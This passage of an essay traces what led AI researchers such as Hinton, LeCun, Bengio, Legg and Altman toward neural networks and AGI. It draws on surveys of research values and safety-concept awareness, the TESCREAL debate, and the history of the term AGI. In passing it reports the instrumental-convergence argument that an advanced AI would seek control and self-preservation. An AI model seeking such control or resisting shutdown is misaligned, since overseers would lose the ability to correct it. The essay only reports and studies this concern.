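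LeCun's account is harder to check. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a January 2026 Financial Times interview in which he said his turning point was reading a book as an engineering student in Paris in the 1980s. The book was about a debate between Noam Chomsky, who argued that people are born with a capacity for language, and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought people learn most of it. LeCun decided Chomsky had to be wrong, because "we learn everything". He has said in other interviews that the same book introduced him to the perceptron, through remarks by Seymour Papert.

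LeCun's work from the time suggests a less extreme view. In his 1989 paper on reading postcodes, he argued for building knowledge of the task into the network's structure and letting the network learn the rest, which is close to Piaget's position. Language Log objects that he also misread Chomsky, but the book could still have started his career even if he misunderstood it.

Bengio has told interviewers since at least 2018 that he discovered neural networks as a graduate student in Montreal in the mid-1980s, by reading papers by Hinton and others. He liked the idea that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain human intelligence and let people build intelligent machines. That aim would include AGI if it succeeded, but Bengio credits it to neural network researchers, not to anyone who wrote about an intelligence explosion.

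The researchers who credit such writers are mostly younger, and many of them work on safety. Their accounts are in some ways better documented than those of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who left no comparable record from the months in which they chose their subject. Legg explained Kurzweil's influence to journalists in 2023, but his 2008 thesis was already called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and Christiano's LessWrong posts date from his student years. But Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had no obvious reason to hide an interest in the singularity when they gave these interviews, because by then it would have made them look far-sighted.

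### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds?

Hinton had heard the early thinkers' arguments long before he accepted them. In 2015 the New Yorker reported a conversation he had with Nick Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". This is the best evidence of his motives from before 2023, because he said it to someone who might have welcomed a different answer.

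Eight years later Hinton left Google. Brown reports that he did so partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). In Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he recalls that "a few people believed" machines could become smarter than humans, while he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or longer. He was admitting that those few people had been right, but he did not say that they had persuaded him.

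His reasons came from comparing machines with brains. He told PBS that for about 50 years he had expected computers to get better as researchers made them more like the brain, but then realised that digital systems might already learn better than the brain does. He was impressed by PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that could explain why a joke was funny. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he also cited GPT-4. In talks that year he stressed that many copies of one digital network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging their connection strengths. A large network has hundreds of billions of these, while people can share knowledge only through something like speech, where a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits.

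Bengio changed his mind in a similar way. He has said that he used ChatGPT in the winter after its November 2022 release and realised that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought. By mid-2023 he was talking about five to twenty years instead of decades or centuries. He had known about the early thinkers' worries for years. In January 2017 he and LeCun sat on a panel about human-level AI at a conference in Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute.

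Surveys suggest that many less famous researchers reacted in the same way. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance moved from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky published no important new argument in that time.

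The systems' abilities better explain why the forecast dates changed than why researchers became afraid, since a program that can explain a joke is not obviously dangerous. When Hinton described the danger in 2023, he said that a machine able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that gaining more control helped with almost any task. Omohundro had made nearly the same argument in 2008, and Bostrom had made it famous. Hinton could have worked it out independently, since it takes only a few steps. But he had talked to Bostrom, and by 2023 anyone who began to worry about superintelligence could read a large literature on it.

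LeCun knew the same systems and arguments but drew the opposite conclusion. In December 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). LeCun thinks that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, so their progress did not alarm him. Seeing what ChatGPT could do was therefore not enough to alarm a researcher, who also had to believe that the same method would continue to work.

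### The reasons researchers give in their papers

The recollections of three famous men may not be typical. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled every quality that its authors presented as desirable.

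Performance appeared in the most papers (96 per cent), followed by generalisation (89), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). Researchers usually used "generalisation" to mean that a method worked on several datasets or tasks, not that it approached human intelligence. Sixty-eight per cent of the papers mentioned no societal need, and 98 per cent mentioned no possible harm.

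Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued using few resources. Researchers more often wanted efficient methods so that they could use bigger models or more data. They already had an ordinary professional reason to want larger networks, which was to beat the previous best result.

Conference papers are a poor guide to private motives, however. Authors write them to satisfy reviewers, and a researcher who hoped to build AGI would gain little by saying so. The study therefore shows which reasons the field accepted in public. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three researchers read 100 abstracts and identified ten common values, including performance, simplicity and usability. None of the ten was the pursuit of human-level intelligence. This result is similar to the earlier study's but not fully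 independent, because the 2025 paper built on that study.

Birhane and colleagues found company authors on 24 per cent of the highly cited papers they studied from 2008 and 2009, and on 55 per cent of those from 2018 and 2019. Their sample probably overstates the companies' share, since *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers receive significantly more citations than academic ones. But the rise is large, and it gives good reason to think that commercial demand influenced what researchers worked on.

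### How many know the early thinkers' ideas?

Field asked AI experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part, or about 10 per cent. Two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. For each idea, the table gives the share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

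| Idea | All experts, % | Academics, % |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33 | 30 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals lead to the same means) | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (acting on what people would want if they were wiser) | 77 | 80 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0 |
| Markov random fields | 41 | 44 |
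| Empirical risk minimisation | 43 | 26 |

The other machine learning item, "machine learning algorithms", was familiar to everyone.

Instrumental convergence is the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, and coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a friendly machine should pursue. If most experts barely knew these ideas two years after ChatGPT, the ideas are very unlikely to have drawn many people into neural network research before 2012. The true share who know them may be even lower, because people interested in safety were probably more willing to answer the survey. The gap looks larger in the abstract than it was, because the 21 per cent described there as having heard of instrumental convergence were only those who knew it fairly well or well.

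People can know an idea without knowing its name. Many of the 43 per cent of respondents who did not know the term "empirical risk minimisation" must still have used the method, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although 63 per cent did not know the usual name for one argument for this view. Respondents could have picked up the idea from a film. The survey also did not ask about Kurzweil or the word "singularity", which are much better known.

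Field suspects that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they do not know the safety literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject silly may not read about it. Field also had his participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One participant criticised a text by likening its extrapolations to Kurzweil's. Only 87 people completed this stage, divided among four texts, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result agrees with Hinton's and Bengio's experience that arguments alone did not move them.

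### Gebru and Torres's case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, could accept nearly all of this evidence, because they argue that the beliefs of most researchers matter less than those of the people who set and fund the field's goals. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their 2024 paper of the same name. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond human limits, Cosmists want to use it to remake the universe, and longtermists think the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

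Gebru and Torres first argue that AGI is an odd engineering goal. Engineers normally decide what a machine is for and then test whether it does that safely. Nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything, and the people who want to build AGI do not agree on what it is. In Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin describe a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Gebru and Torres conclude that something other than engineering must explain why companies spend billions on AGI.

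They find the explanation in a group of people who were involved at every stage, from popularising the name AGI to founding and funding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even people who feared AGI helped, because anyone who expects it to bring either paradise or extinction can conclude that the right people must build it first. Altman reasoned almost exactly this way in 2015.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 discussion, Gebru recalls hearing more than ten years earlier that Thiel had told an effective altruism conference to work on AI to save the world. She found this ridiculous. She says the people who thought like this were "fringe" at the time, and many researchers laughed at Musk's warnings. According to her, researchers could avoid this group until a few years later, when it was behind too much of the field's funding.

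Gebru and Torres also trace transhumanism, and through it the wish to build AGI, to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's institute DAIR, presents this claim as central to their paper. One of their links is the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Readers who doubt that eugenics explains much about OpenAI can still accept that believers in the singularity made AGI a well-funded goal, which is the only one of the two claims that bears on the early thinkers' influence.

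The history of the laboratories gives them a good deal of support on that narrower claim. If, as Gebru recalls, such people were still fringe in about 2013, they can have had little to do with AlexNet or the methods before it. Torres seems to agree about the timing. The summary of *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia-style entry by Torres, says that the movement became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015.

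### Is the bundle one thing?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan replies that the seven movements share some premises but don't form one ideology. Brennan compares them to American political parties, which disagree bitterly but both accept elections and free speech. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths. Both think that AI is one of the most important technologies in history and that the future will be strange. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

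If the same beliefs lead one person to build AGI and another to demand a ban, those beliefs alone do not explain why anyone builds it. Something else must separate Altman from Yudkowsky, such as ambition, money or a different estimate of the danger. Gebru and Torres can answer that the shared beliefs still mattered because they made AGI seem worth fighting over. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying the ideologies drive the race.

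### How old is the wish to build AGI?

The aim is also older than any organised transhumanist movement. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and teaching it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon used the name "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal started from the idea that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Its topics included networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. Good's first remarks on an explosion of machine intelligence came four years later.

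Turing complicates the comparison because he also predicted that machines would take control. If he counts as one of the early AI-safety and singularity thinkers, the field's founding ambition came partly from them. But whether or not he counts, his example is evidence against Gebru and Torres's explanation, because he wrote before Extropians, rationalists and effective altruists existed.

The case for the influence of singularity thinking is stronger than this chronology suggests. After the early promises failed, most AI researchers stopped talking about human-level machines and worked on narrower tasks. The Dartmouth proposal alone cannot explain why the goal of building such machines came back. The singularity circle kept that goal alive while it was unfashionable and gave it a new name, artificial general intelligence.

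Mark Gubrud's use of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 had little effect. He was writing about nanotechnology and the danger of a new arms race, and used the term for machines that could replace human intelligence in industry or war. In about 2002, Goertzel was planning to call a book about thinking machines "Real AI" when Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" to him. The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Globaia, some of its contributors noted that general intelligence was still almost a taboo subject. Peter Voss, another entrepreneur, also claims to have helped coin the term. All the people who may have coined it were outside mainstream neural network research.

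The early thinkers can therefore take credit for the name "AGI", but other terms could easily have replaced it. McCarthy and others had been writing about "human-level AI", and philosophers had used "strong AI". LeCun wants to build machines as intelligent as people, but he dislikes the term AGI and traces his interest to Piaget. Without Legg and Goertzel, some researchers would still have wanted to build thinking machines, as Turing did. They would have found it harder to fund the work around 2010, when commercial investors wanted to know what the product was.

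By the time the large sums arrived, investors could more easily see what the product would be. A machine that can do most economically valuable work would be worth a great deal to an investor who had never heard of Good or Vinge. OpenAI had defined AGI in those terms the year before Microsoft first invested in the company. Singularity beliefs help explain why someone founded an AGI laboratory before it could sell anything, but the ordinary pursuit of profit explains much of the spending since.

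### Altman and Hassabis on the singularity

In 2026 the heads of the AI laboratories began to use the early thinkers' word "singularity". Sam Altman said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* adds that he had been "waiting for this" his whole life, and quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential".

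This is poor evidence of early influence, because both men said it after the systems had become powerful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, also reports Altman's memory that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it themselves. Altman's 2015 essays, which praise Bostrom, are much better evidence, because he wrote them before OpenAI had built anything.

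For Hassabis, later adoption is more likely, because he had wanted to build AI since his teens and never belonged to singularity circles.

The word "singularity" has also changed meaning. Vinge and Kurzweil both meant an unmistakable break in history. In June 2025, Altman wrote of a "gentle singularity", in which impressive new abilities quickly become routine and daily life goes on. Someone who had never read either writer could have called the progress of 2026 a singularity because the word was already famous.
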